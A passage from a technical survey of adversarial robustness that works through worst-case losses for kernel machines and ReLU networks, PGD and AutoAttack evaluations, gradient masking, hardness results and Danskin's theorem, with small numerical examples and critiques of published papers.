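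ℓ(f(x)) + ε·|ℓ′(f(x))|·‖∇f(x)‖*,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Both factors of the product depend on f, and a product of this kind need not be convex. For the logistic loss with x = 1, label +1, score w·x and ε = 1, the estimate is 0.69, 0.58 and 0.37 at w = 0, 1 and 2. The middle value exceeds the average of the other two, 0.53, so the estimate is not convex. The exact worst-case loss is 0.69 at all three weights.

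Yadav and colleagues restore convexity for two classes by replacing |ℓ′| with its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The penalty is then ε‖∇f(x)‖*, which is convex in f because the gradient is linear in f. For a nonlinear score, the result is an upper bound on the robust loss only up to an error that vanishes for small ε, although they describe it as an upper bound without this qualification. In the example with three kernels, the slope at 0 is about 0.14, so the penalty accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the score at ε = 1.5, but the score actually falls by 3. With more than two classes, their method also restricts the coefficients to a non-convex set to save memory.

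Another drawback of the exact problem is that the best function may not be a finite sum of kernels. The usual representer theorem does not apply because the objective depends on f throughout each ball, not just at the training inputs. The approximation has a finite solution, but each training example contributes one coefficient for the kernel and one for each of its partial derivatives. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and two classes, that makes about 47 million coefficients instead of 60,000.

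### Disturbing the features instead

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the hard search by adding the disturbance after the feature map. The model receives φ(x) + d, where d is any vector in feature space with norm at most ρ. (They write δ for this radius.) The score is linear in d, so the formula for linear regression under an ℓ2 limit applies, and the worst-case squared loss is

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

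The same substitution extends the equivalence theorem of Xu and colleagues to kernel machines. When the data are not separable in feature space, a norm-regularised kernel support vector machine is therefore robust to feature-space disturbances whose combined size is bounded.

This loss is an upper bound on the loss under input disturbances. An input disturbance δ changes the feature vector by φ(x + δ) − φ(x). If the length of that change is at most ρ, the change is one of the permitted vectors d, so the maximum loss over d is at least the maximum over all such δ. The maximum over d is usually larger, because most vectors φ(x) + d are not the features of any input.

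To use the bound, we need to know which input disturbances it covers. The squared distance between two feature vectors is k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′), which for the Gaussian kernel is 2 − 2k(x, x′). It is at most ρ² if e^(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²) is at least 1 − ρ²/2. For ρ below √2, this means

‖x − x′‖₂² ≤ (1/γ)·ln(2/(2 − ρ²)).

The paper prints ρ here instead of ρ². Its appendix defines the feature distance as a norm but then sets it equal to 2 − 2k, which is the squared norm. The same error affects the exponential kernel, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖₂), and the corresponding ℓ1 kernel. The table gives the input radius for γ = 1.

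| Feature radius ρ | Gaussian, correct | Gaussian, as printed | Exponential, correct | Exponential, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.226 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.536 | 0.134 | 0.288 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For ρ below 1, the printed formula overstates the size of the disturbances that the theorem covers. The general inequality, the training method and the experiments do not depend on this conversion. At ρ = √2, the feature ball contains every input's feature vector, because any two feature vectors of the Gaussian kernel are less than √2 apart.

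The bound is looser at some inputs than at others. Let f(x) = k(x, 0) with γ = 1, so that ‖f‖ = 1. For ρ = 0.1, the bound on the change in score is 0.1. An input disturbance of 0.071 changes the score by only 0.005 at the peak, x = 0, but by 0.06 where the slope is steepest.

### Solving the feature problem

Training now minimises the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρ‖f‖)², which is convex in f and has no inner maximisation left. The algorithm uses the identity that, for positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, reached at η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, η = 0.75 gives 12 + 4 = 16. Here a is an example's absolute residual and b is ρ‖f‖. The method alternates between two steps:

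1. Fit a kernel ridge regression in which example i has weight 1/ηᵢ.
2. Recompute each ηᵢ, and set λ to the average of ρ²/(1 − ηᵢ).

Each fit takes time proportional to n³, and a few rounds are usually enough. A small stabilising constant prevents division by zero and guarantees convergence, and the solution approaches the exact optimum as this constant shrinks. The evaluation and optimality guarantees therefore hold again, but only for disturbances of the features.

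Like min-max linear regression, the method is also insensitive to noise. With ρ proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the error at the undisturbed training inputs is proportional to σR/√n, where σ is the noise level and R is the norm of the true function. For kernel ridge regression with λ chosen without knowing σ/R, the bound is proportional to (σ² + R²)/√n. In simulations with smooth target functions, the default ρ did about as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. It adapted less well to a non-smooth target, where its test error with the Gaussian kernel fell like n^(−0.13), compared with n^(−0.24) for cross-validated ridge regression.

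The researchers then attacked the inputs of the trained models. On the abalone data, which relate the age of shellfish to eight measurements, the share of variance explained was as follows (a negative value is worse than a constant prediction):

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature disturbances, default ρ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
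| Feature disturbances, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input disturbances, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default feature method also beat ridge regression under the largest ℓ∞ attack on the other four datasets. The last row is surprising, since training on input disturbances targets the attack in the last column. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature problem is easier to optimise. That seems likely, because the input-trained model behaves almost like one with no robust training. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how well an exact solution of the input problem would perform. The strength of the training disturbances is also unclear, since their radius is 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table.

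### Do kernel machines resist attacks better than networks?

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with neural networks mainly on three datasets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They attacked each model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. As a check they used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. Their Laplacian kernel, e^(−‖x − x′‖₂/σ), is the exponential kernel above with γ = 1/σ. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet a large one. None of the models in this table had robust training. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the attacks are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

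| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
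| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |

The paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust than networks. The difference is large on FashionMNIST, but on KMNIST both networks do better at 8/255 than every kernel machine in the table, and the order changes only at larger radii. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most 4 percentage points, and LeNet is comparable to the kernel machines or better.

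Some kernel machines also outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST at a radius of 40/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4 per cent accuracy, against 28.0 per cent for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1 per cent for a fully connected network. But the networks had been trained at 16/255, so the test radius was two and a half times the training radius. Ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5 per cent. With the researchers' gradient penalty, the logistic model classified 88.4 per cent of undisturbed KMNIST images correctly and 82.4 per cent at 20/255. Training with the penalty took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds without it and 12 to 15 minutes for the adversarially trained networks.

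All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, and such bounds can be loose. One example comes from a related model, the random-feature classifier, which approximates a kernel with a finite random sample of features. On KMNIST at 20/255, a classifier with 50,000 Laplacian features kept an accuracy of 81.1 per cent under the gradient attack but only 8.6 per cent under SPSA. SPSA was the weaker attack on the true kernel machines, which Yadav and colleagues take as a sign that the gradient attack works properly. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because SPSA also follows a local slope and would stop at the same poor local maximum in the example with three kernels.

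The feature-space inequality could in principle give certified accuracy. A Gaussian kernel machine with two classes keeps its answer under every ℓ2 disturbance up to ε if the margin exceeds

‖f‖·√(2 − 2e^(−γε²)).

An ℓ∞ disturbance of 8/255 on 784 pixels can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 0.88. With a length scale of 2 (γ = 1/8), the square root is 0.43, so a margin of 1 suffices only if ‖f‖ is below 2.3. A function that fits tens of thousands of images probably has a much larger norm. This supports Yadav and colleagues' objection that a ball in feature space is often over-conservative, although they provide no guarantee of their own.

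### Earlier findings that kernel machines are fragile

Biggio's group had already successfully attacked nonlinear support vector machines in 2013, and Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that found linear and Gaussian support vector machines not robust. They attribute the difference from their own results to the choice of kernel and to tuning, and cite Han and Rubinstein (2017), who made Gaussian support vector machines much harder to attack by carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness. In their own experiments, too, smoother kernels lowered robust accuracy and shorter length scales raised it. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun Wang's models with different settings. Their tuned Gaussian support vector machine was also fragile on FashionMNIST, where its accuracy fell to 8.3 per cent under disturbances of 20/255 and to 0.01 per cent at 40/255.

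## Finding the worst disturbance of a neural network

As with a kernel machine, the main difficulty is that a neural network's score is a nonlinear function of the input. The loss is also non-convex in the parameters, but this does not affect the inner maximisation, which keeps the parameters fixed. That maximisation is still so hard that nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss of most networks in practical use.

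### A network with three hidden units

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(a) = max(0, a). Each hidden unit computes a linear function of its inputs and applies the ReLU to the result. If the result is positive, the unit is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches state, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The score is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, and its slope can change wherever a unit switches.

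Consider a network with one input and three hidden units. At one training example, its margin depends on the disturbance δ as

f(δ) = 1 − 0.4·relu(δ) + 0.2·relu(−δ) − 3·relu(−δ − 0.5),

where δ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

| δ | −1 | −0.893 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hinge loss | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

To the right of 0, the margin falls gently to 0.6. To the left it rises at first, but at −0.5 the third unit becomes active, and from there the margin drops steeply to −0.3.

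A search that starts near δ = 0 and moves in the direction that lowers the margin goes right and ends at δ = 1. It has to start slightly to either side of 0, because at exactly 0 two units are at their kinks, where most software sets the slope to zero. No small permitted move from δ = 1 lowers the margin, so this point is a local minimum of the margin and a local maximum of the loss. The search would return a correct classification with a hinge loss of 0.4, but the true worst case is δ = −1, where the classifier is wrong and the hinge loss is 1.3.

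Random starting points help only if at least one of them lies below −0.5. A uniform random start has a one in four chance of landing there, so the chance that ten independent starts all miss is 5.6 per cent.

The search can miss the minimum margin because the output weights −0.4 and −3 add concave terms. The ReLU of a linear function is convex, so if all three weights were positive, the margin would be convex in δ and the search would find its minimum. Restricting the signs would help with only one of the two labels, since the margin for the label −1 is the negative of the score.

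### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from proofs

The worst-case loss is a maximum over all permitted disturbances, so the loss at any one of them is a lower bound on it. Finding δ = 1 proves that the worst-case hinge loss is at least 0.4, but repeated searches that end at the same point can't rule out a higher loss elsewhere. An evaluation guarantee needs an upper bound, which has to account for every permitted disturbance.

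We can bound the three-unit network's worst-case loss from above by considering each unit separately. The first unit can lower the margin by at most 0.4 and the third by at most 1.5, while the second never lowers it. The margin is therefore at least −0.9, and the hinge loss is at most 1.9. This bound is loose because no single δ activates both the first and third units. Together with the search result, it places the worst-case loss between 0.4 and 1.9.

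The same asymmetry applies to accuracies. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 test images, counting images that the classifier already gets wrong, and a proof shows that 450 others are classified correctly under every allowed disturbance. The measured robust accuracy is 60 per cent, the certified accuracy is 45 per cent, and the true robust accuracy lies between them.

For small networks, treating each linear piece separately can close the gap. The three-unit network has three pieces, so it is enough to check the margin at their endpoints, −1, −0.5, 0 and 1. With many inputs, finding the smallest margin on one piece is a linear program. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of active and inactive states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

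Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoid most of these combinations in *Reluplex*. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only when the repairs keep failing. They applied it to 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, built as a prototype for a collision-avoidance system in unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small disturbances of certain inputs don't change the advice.

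Although these networks have only five inputs, a single check can take a few hours, according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They found the method infeasible even for a small MNIST classifier.

### How the search can encode a logic puzzle

Katz and colleagues also proposed a proof that the problem is hard in general. They claim that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies some linear constraints and whose output satisfies others. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking a harmful disturbance takes only one run of the network, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for every robust network, that no such disturbance exists.

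Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three terms in a clause, where "not c" has the value 1 − c, the network computes

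y = 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some choice of zeros and ones gives y = 1 for every clause.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, every y is 1, so every formula would appear satisfiable. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues add the expression relu(τ − x) + relu(x − 1 + τ), with a small number τ, and require it to lie between 0 and τ. As printed, the test fails because the expression is zero at x = 0.5, which the test allows. Requiring the expression to equal τ would work, since for x between 0 and 1 this happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

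Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, find and repair flaws in this step and in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, so the claim stands. They also prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A network with ten ReLUs requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

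A search for the worst disturbance in a norm ball looks simpler, because it involves only the ball and one number to maximise. But this form can encode 3-SAT as well. For a formula with n clauses and k variables, let the score be

S(x) = y₁ + … + yₙ + n·(|x₁ − 0.5| + … + |x_k − 0.5|),

where every input lies between 0 and 1. These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose entries are all 0.5. Since |a| = relu(a) + relu(−a), the score is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Moving an input to the nearer end of its range raises the last part by n times the distance moved. It lowers the sum of the y values by at most the same amount, provided that no clause mentions a variable twice. So the largest score occurs at a corner of the ball. It is n + nk/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 + nk/2 if it isn't. An efficient way to find the worst disturbance of every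 such network would therefore solve 3-SAT.

### Boxes, ℓ1 balls and approximate answers

In Lemma 2 of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) show that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard for some parameters θ of ReLU networks whose loss can be evaluated in polynomial time. The lemma applies to uncertainty sets that restrict each input number to its own interval, which include ℓ∞ balls but not ℓ1 or ℓ2 balls. The parameters must describe a family of networks, one for each formula, because a single fixed network is a finite problem. The lemma does not imply that the problem is hard for every θ.

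Approximate answers are easy to find for many NP-hard problems, and Weng and colleagues examine whether this holds for the smallest ℓ1 disturbance that changes a network's classification. Let r₀ be the size of that disturbance, and let r be a radius that an algorithm proves safe. The approximation ratio r₀/r is 1 for a perfect algorithm. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1))·ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons.

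The o(1) term vanishes as n grows, so the theorem concerns large networks in general and sets no exact limit for a given size. As a rough guide, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons, so no efficient algorithm could be guaranteed to certify much more than a ninth of the true radius for every network of that size.

The proof encodes the set-cover problem, the task of finding the smallest number of sets that together contain every element of a list. Changing an input corresponds to choosing a set, and the ℓ1 size of the disturbance counts the chosen sets. The theorem doesn't extend to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ disturbances. It also concerns the smallest harmful disturbance rather than the largest loss at a fixed radius.

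### What hardness leaves open about a trained network

These results rule out an algorithm that is fast and exact, or even guaranteed to be nearly exact, for every network in the class. But the networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and training on photographs might never produce networks like them. A particular network may also be easy because most of its units cannot switch within the ball. If only 12 of 10,000 units can switch, solving at most 4,096 linear programs gives the exact answer.

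The hardness of finding the worst disturbance doesn't protect a model from attack either, because an attacker needs only a harmful one. In the three-unit network, every δ below −0.893 is harmful. Mądry and colleagues compare the limits on an attacker's computing power with those in cryptography, where adversaries may use only polynomial time. The analogy is weakened by a difference in the kind of hardness, since a cipher must be hard to break for nearly every key, whereas NP-hardness only means that some instances are hard.

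Weng and colleagues provide some direct evidence on trained networks. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ disturbance that turns an image's label into a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 100 images:

| Network | Radius proved safe | Exact smallest disturbance | Smallest found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
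| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.024 | unknown | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0013 | unknown | 0.022 |

On the two tiny networks, the attack came within 4 and 19 per cent of the exact value, much closer than the proved bounds were. So gradient attacks can be quite accurate, despite the hardness theorems. It is unclear whether this holds for large networks, because the exact method was infeasible there. The proved and attacked radii of the last network differ by a factor of 16, and the true value could be anywhere in between.

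### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard approximate inner maximisation. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Add a fixed step α to every input number whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α where the entry is negative.
4. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and every pixel to its valid range.
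5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The method increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. In the three-unit network, with the logistic loss and a step size of 0.25, it starts at 0.1 and moves to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The next step would lead to 1.1, so the method clips it to 1 and stays there. If it starts at −0.6, it reaches the true worst case, −1, in two steps.

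With a single step, PGD is nearly the same as the fast gradient sign method, which finds the worst disturbance exactly for a linear classifier with the logistic loss. But Mądry and colleagues found that neural networks trained against large one-step disturbances adapted only to that attack and showed no robustness against PGD, so they trained on disturbances from PGD instead. At each update, the training algorithm treats the disturbed inputs as ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under conditions that networks do not fully meet.

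Most later work followed the pattern of their 2017 results. For MNIST, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained with 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 8/255 and trained with seven steps of size 2/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that the trained networks classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
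|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| One sign step | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8 | 45.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3 | not reported |

Robust training greatly improved accuracy under attack. Without it, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent under a single sign step. The measured accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. With more steps and starting points, the attack lowered the robustly trained MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2 to 89.3 per cent, so none of the weaker attacks had found the worst disturbance of every image.

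Robust training also needed bigger networks. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network, and the loss under attack fell as the network grew. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training gave them good accuracy.

### Does agreement between 100,000 searches prove anything?

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD solves the inner problem well enough in practice. For several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two. Yet the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones had much smaller losses.

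From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much larger loss might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that a network has 100 inputs and that its margin is the average of 100 copies of the three-unit function, one for each input:

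F(δ) = (f(δ₁) + … + f(δ₁₀₀))/100.

PGD moves each δ_j separately. From a random start, each δ_j ends at −1 with probability 1/4 and at 1 otherwise, so the search has 2^100 possible end points. The average final margin is 0.375, and about 70 per cent of runs end between 0.34 and 0.41. The lowest margin in 100,000 runs would be about 0.2, so the classification would look safe. But the true minimum is −0.3, and a single run reaches it with probability about 6 × 10^(−61).

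The minimum of this formula is easy to find by treating each input separately, and there is no reason to expect trained networks to behave this way. The example only shows that the final losses of many searches can agree closely and still be far from the worst case. When they agree, we learn that more restarts of the same search will improve the result little. The comparison with exact values on tiny networks is better evidence for the accuracy of gradient attacks, although these networks are far too small for most uses.

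### Defences that hid their gradients

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without removing any harmful disturbances, which is known as gradient masking. For example, multiplying the score of the three-unit network by 100 changes neither its classifications nor the set of harmful disturbances. But the margin at δ = 0 becomes 100, where the slope of the logistic loss is about 4 × 10^(−44). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic commonly rounds such a number to zero, so PGD never moves and the network seems perfectly robust.

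Defensive distillation failed for roughly this reason. It trains a network with all its scores divided by a large constant, called the temperature, and removes the division afterwards. The finished network has very large scores, and its loss has almost no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2016 with attacks that use the gradient of the scores instead of the gradient of the loss.

Other defences rounded the input, which makes the gradient zero or undefined, or resized images at random, so that each gradient is computed on a slightly different network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and concluded that seven depended on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The random-feature classifier that resisted a gradient attack but not SPSA seems to have the same problem.

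Adversarial training with PGD has held up much better. Some of the evidence comes from proofs rather than attacks, so hidden gradients cannot inflate it. For an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, Weng and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.018 after ordinary training, 0.027 after defensive distillation and 0.147 after adversarial training at ε = 0.3. These are lower bounds, so the small value for distillation doesn't prove that the distilled network is fragile. After adversarial training, however, no disturbance within an average of at least 49 per cent of the intended radius can change the network's prediction to the second most likely label.

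Signs of gradient masking include an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients beating one that does, and an attack with an unlimited radius failing. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can already turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can remain accurate. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to question an earlier paper's claim of 70 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.7. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks, including the comparison of attacks with and without gradients.

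### Robust accuracy after AutoAttack

Researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks of convergence and variety of attacks. It combines four:

- AutoPGD, which here raises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that is a ratio of score differences, so multiplying every score by 100 has no effect on it;
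- FAB, which looks for the smallest disturbance that reaches a chosen wrong class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In a large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications had reported for almost every defence. Many published figures had therefore been too high, including those for some defences that were not designed to hide gradients.

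RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main list uses CIFAR-10 and the same radius of 8/255 as the 2017 experiments. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on this list, published between 2018 and 2024, and 20 on the corresponding list for ℓ2 disturbances. RobustBench lists an accuracy of 59.53 per cent for a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues. *Auto-ART* cites 43.21 per cent for a 2020 model by Wong and colleagues, which it treats as a baseline, and 70.69 per cent for a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues.

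*Auto-ART* calls the 2023 model the state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it fifth on CIFAR-10 and puts a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The best robust accuracy is therefore above 70.69 per cent, at least about 25 percentage points higher than the 45.8 per cent of 2017. The 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower it, so the two are not strictly comparable. The gain is still modest for a dataset of ten classes and tiny images, on which ordinary networks reached 95.2 per cent without an attack in 2017.

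Small differences between published accuracies mean little unless the evaluations match. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than the leaderboard's.

AutoAttack is also a search, so all these accuracies remain upper bounds. Liang and colleagues ran two of its attacks for longer than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a larger collection. The attacks often found their most harmful disturbances only after AutoAttack's default stopping point, and for some images even the longer limit may have been too short. They propose a solver that measures how close its answer is to a stationary point, where no small permitted move improves the result to first order. This measure can reveal a search that stopped too early, but it cannot detect a poor local maximum,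 such as δ = 1 in the three-unit network.

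## Minimising the worst-case loss of a neural network

Even if we could find the worst disturbance of every training input exactly, we would still have to find parameters θ that make the worst-case loss small. For a neural network, that loss is not convex in θ, so training is not guaranteed to find the global minimum. The loss also has kinks, even where the ordinary loss is smooth, because the worst disturbance can jump from one place to another as θ changes. These kinks are less of a problem than one might expect.

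### Danskin's theorem

Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one training example, let ∇g be its gradient with respect to θ, and let φ(θ) be the largest value of g(θ, δ) over the uncertainty set. Gradient descent on φ needs the slope of a maximum, which Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, provides. The uncertainty set must be closed and bounded, and ∇g must vary continuously with both θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest slope among the worst disturbances:

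φ′(θ; h) = max of h·∇g(θ, δ) over all δ with g(θ, δ) = φ(θ).

The theorem does not require convexity. If there is only one worst disturbance δ*, φ has an ordinary gradient, ∇g(θ, δ*). Training can then use the disturbed input as ordinary data, without accounting for how δ* changes with θ.

When several disturbances are tied for worst, φ can have a kink. In the earlier regression with x = 1, y = 1 and disturbances of up to 0.5, the best weight was w = 1, where δ = −0.5 and δ = 0.5 both cause a loss of 0.25. The gradients of the loss with respect to w are −0.5 and 1.5 respectively. As w increases from 1, φ changes at the larger of these rates, 1.5. As w decreases, the signs reverse, and φ changes at the larger of 0.5 and −1.5, which is 0.5. Both rates are positive, so the worst-case loss rises in both directions, as it should at a minimum. Ties like this are common at min-max solutions, because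 the highest loss can often be lowered until another disturbance causes an equal loss.

### A step that raises the worst-case loss

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem. They claim that a small step against the gradient ∇g at any worst disturbance lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero.

Their proof applies the theorem to the direction +h and finds a slope of at least h·h, which is positive. So φ rises along h, and they conclude that it falls along −h. This conclusion would follow if φ were differentiable, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions. The theorem gives the slope along −h as the largest value of −h·∇g(θ, δ) over all the worst disturbances δ, which may be positive.

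*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample. Lecture slides by co-author Cevher, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple version. The loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the worst-case loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent decreases θ, which raises |θ|.

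One might object that θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the loss. But the corollary also fails at points where the loss can still fall. Let

g(θ, δ) = (1 − δ)·θ₁ + δ·(−2θ₁ + θ₂), with δ between 0 and 1.

This is linear in δ, so φ(θ) is the larger of θ₁ and −2θ₁ + θ₂. At θ = (0, 0) the two are equal, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

| Direction of the step | Slope of θ₁ | Slope of −2θ₁ + θ₂ | Slope of φ |
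|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), against the gradient at δ = 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −1), against the gradient at δ = 1 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Moving downhill along either gradient raises the worst-case loss, but moving in the direction (−1, −3) lowers it. This is the downhill direction at δ = 0.3, where the gradient is (0.1, 0.3). Although δ = 0.3 is a worst disturbance, every other δ causes the same loss, so an attack could return any of them instead. Models other than neural networks can also have this problem, since the maximum of two linear functions is convex.

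At an exact tie, the loss rises however small the step is. Away from a tie, a small enough step does lower the loss, but a step of ordinary size may cross the tie and land where another disturbance is worse. Mądry and colleagues set aside the kinks of the ReLU because training will practically never land exactly on one. This argument is weaker for ties between disturbances, because minimisation moves the parameters towards them.

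Cevher argues that ties matter in practice because attacks from different starting points end at clearly different disturbances with similar losses, as they did in the 100,000 searches of Mądry and colleagues. Similar losses are not exact ties, so the observation shows that a step may often change which disturbance is worst, but not that the corollary fails at typical points of training.

### Why convex problems tolerate such steps

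Gradient steps still work for convex models because they reduce the distance to better parameters, even when they temporarily raise the loss. Let s be the gradient at one of the worst disturbances, and move from θ to θ⁺ = θ − ηs, where η is the step size. For any other parameters θ′,

‖θ⁺ − θ′‖² = ‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η·s·(θ − θ′) + η²‖s‖².

If g is convex in θ, then s·(θ − θ′) is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ′). This is the linear lower bound that the cutting-plane method used, and it holds for whichever worst disturbance the search returns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on the same fact, that the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient, meaning the slope of a linear function that touches φ at θ and never exceeds it. Hence

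‖θ⁺ − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η·(φ(θ) − φ(θ′)) + η²‖s‖².

If θ′ is better than θ and η is small enough, the step moves closer to θ′. Here is what happens in the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, starting at (0, 0) with the gradient (1, 0), and with θ′ = (−1, −3), where φ = −1:

| Steps taken | θ | φ(θ) | Squared distance to θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 9.81 |
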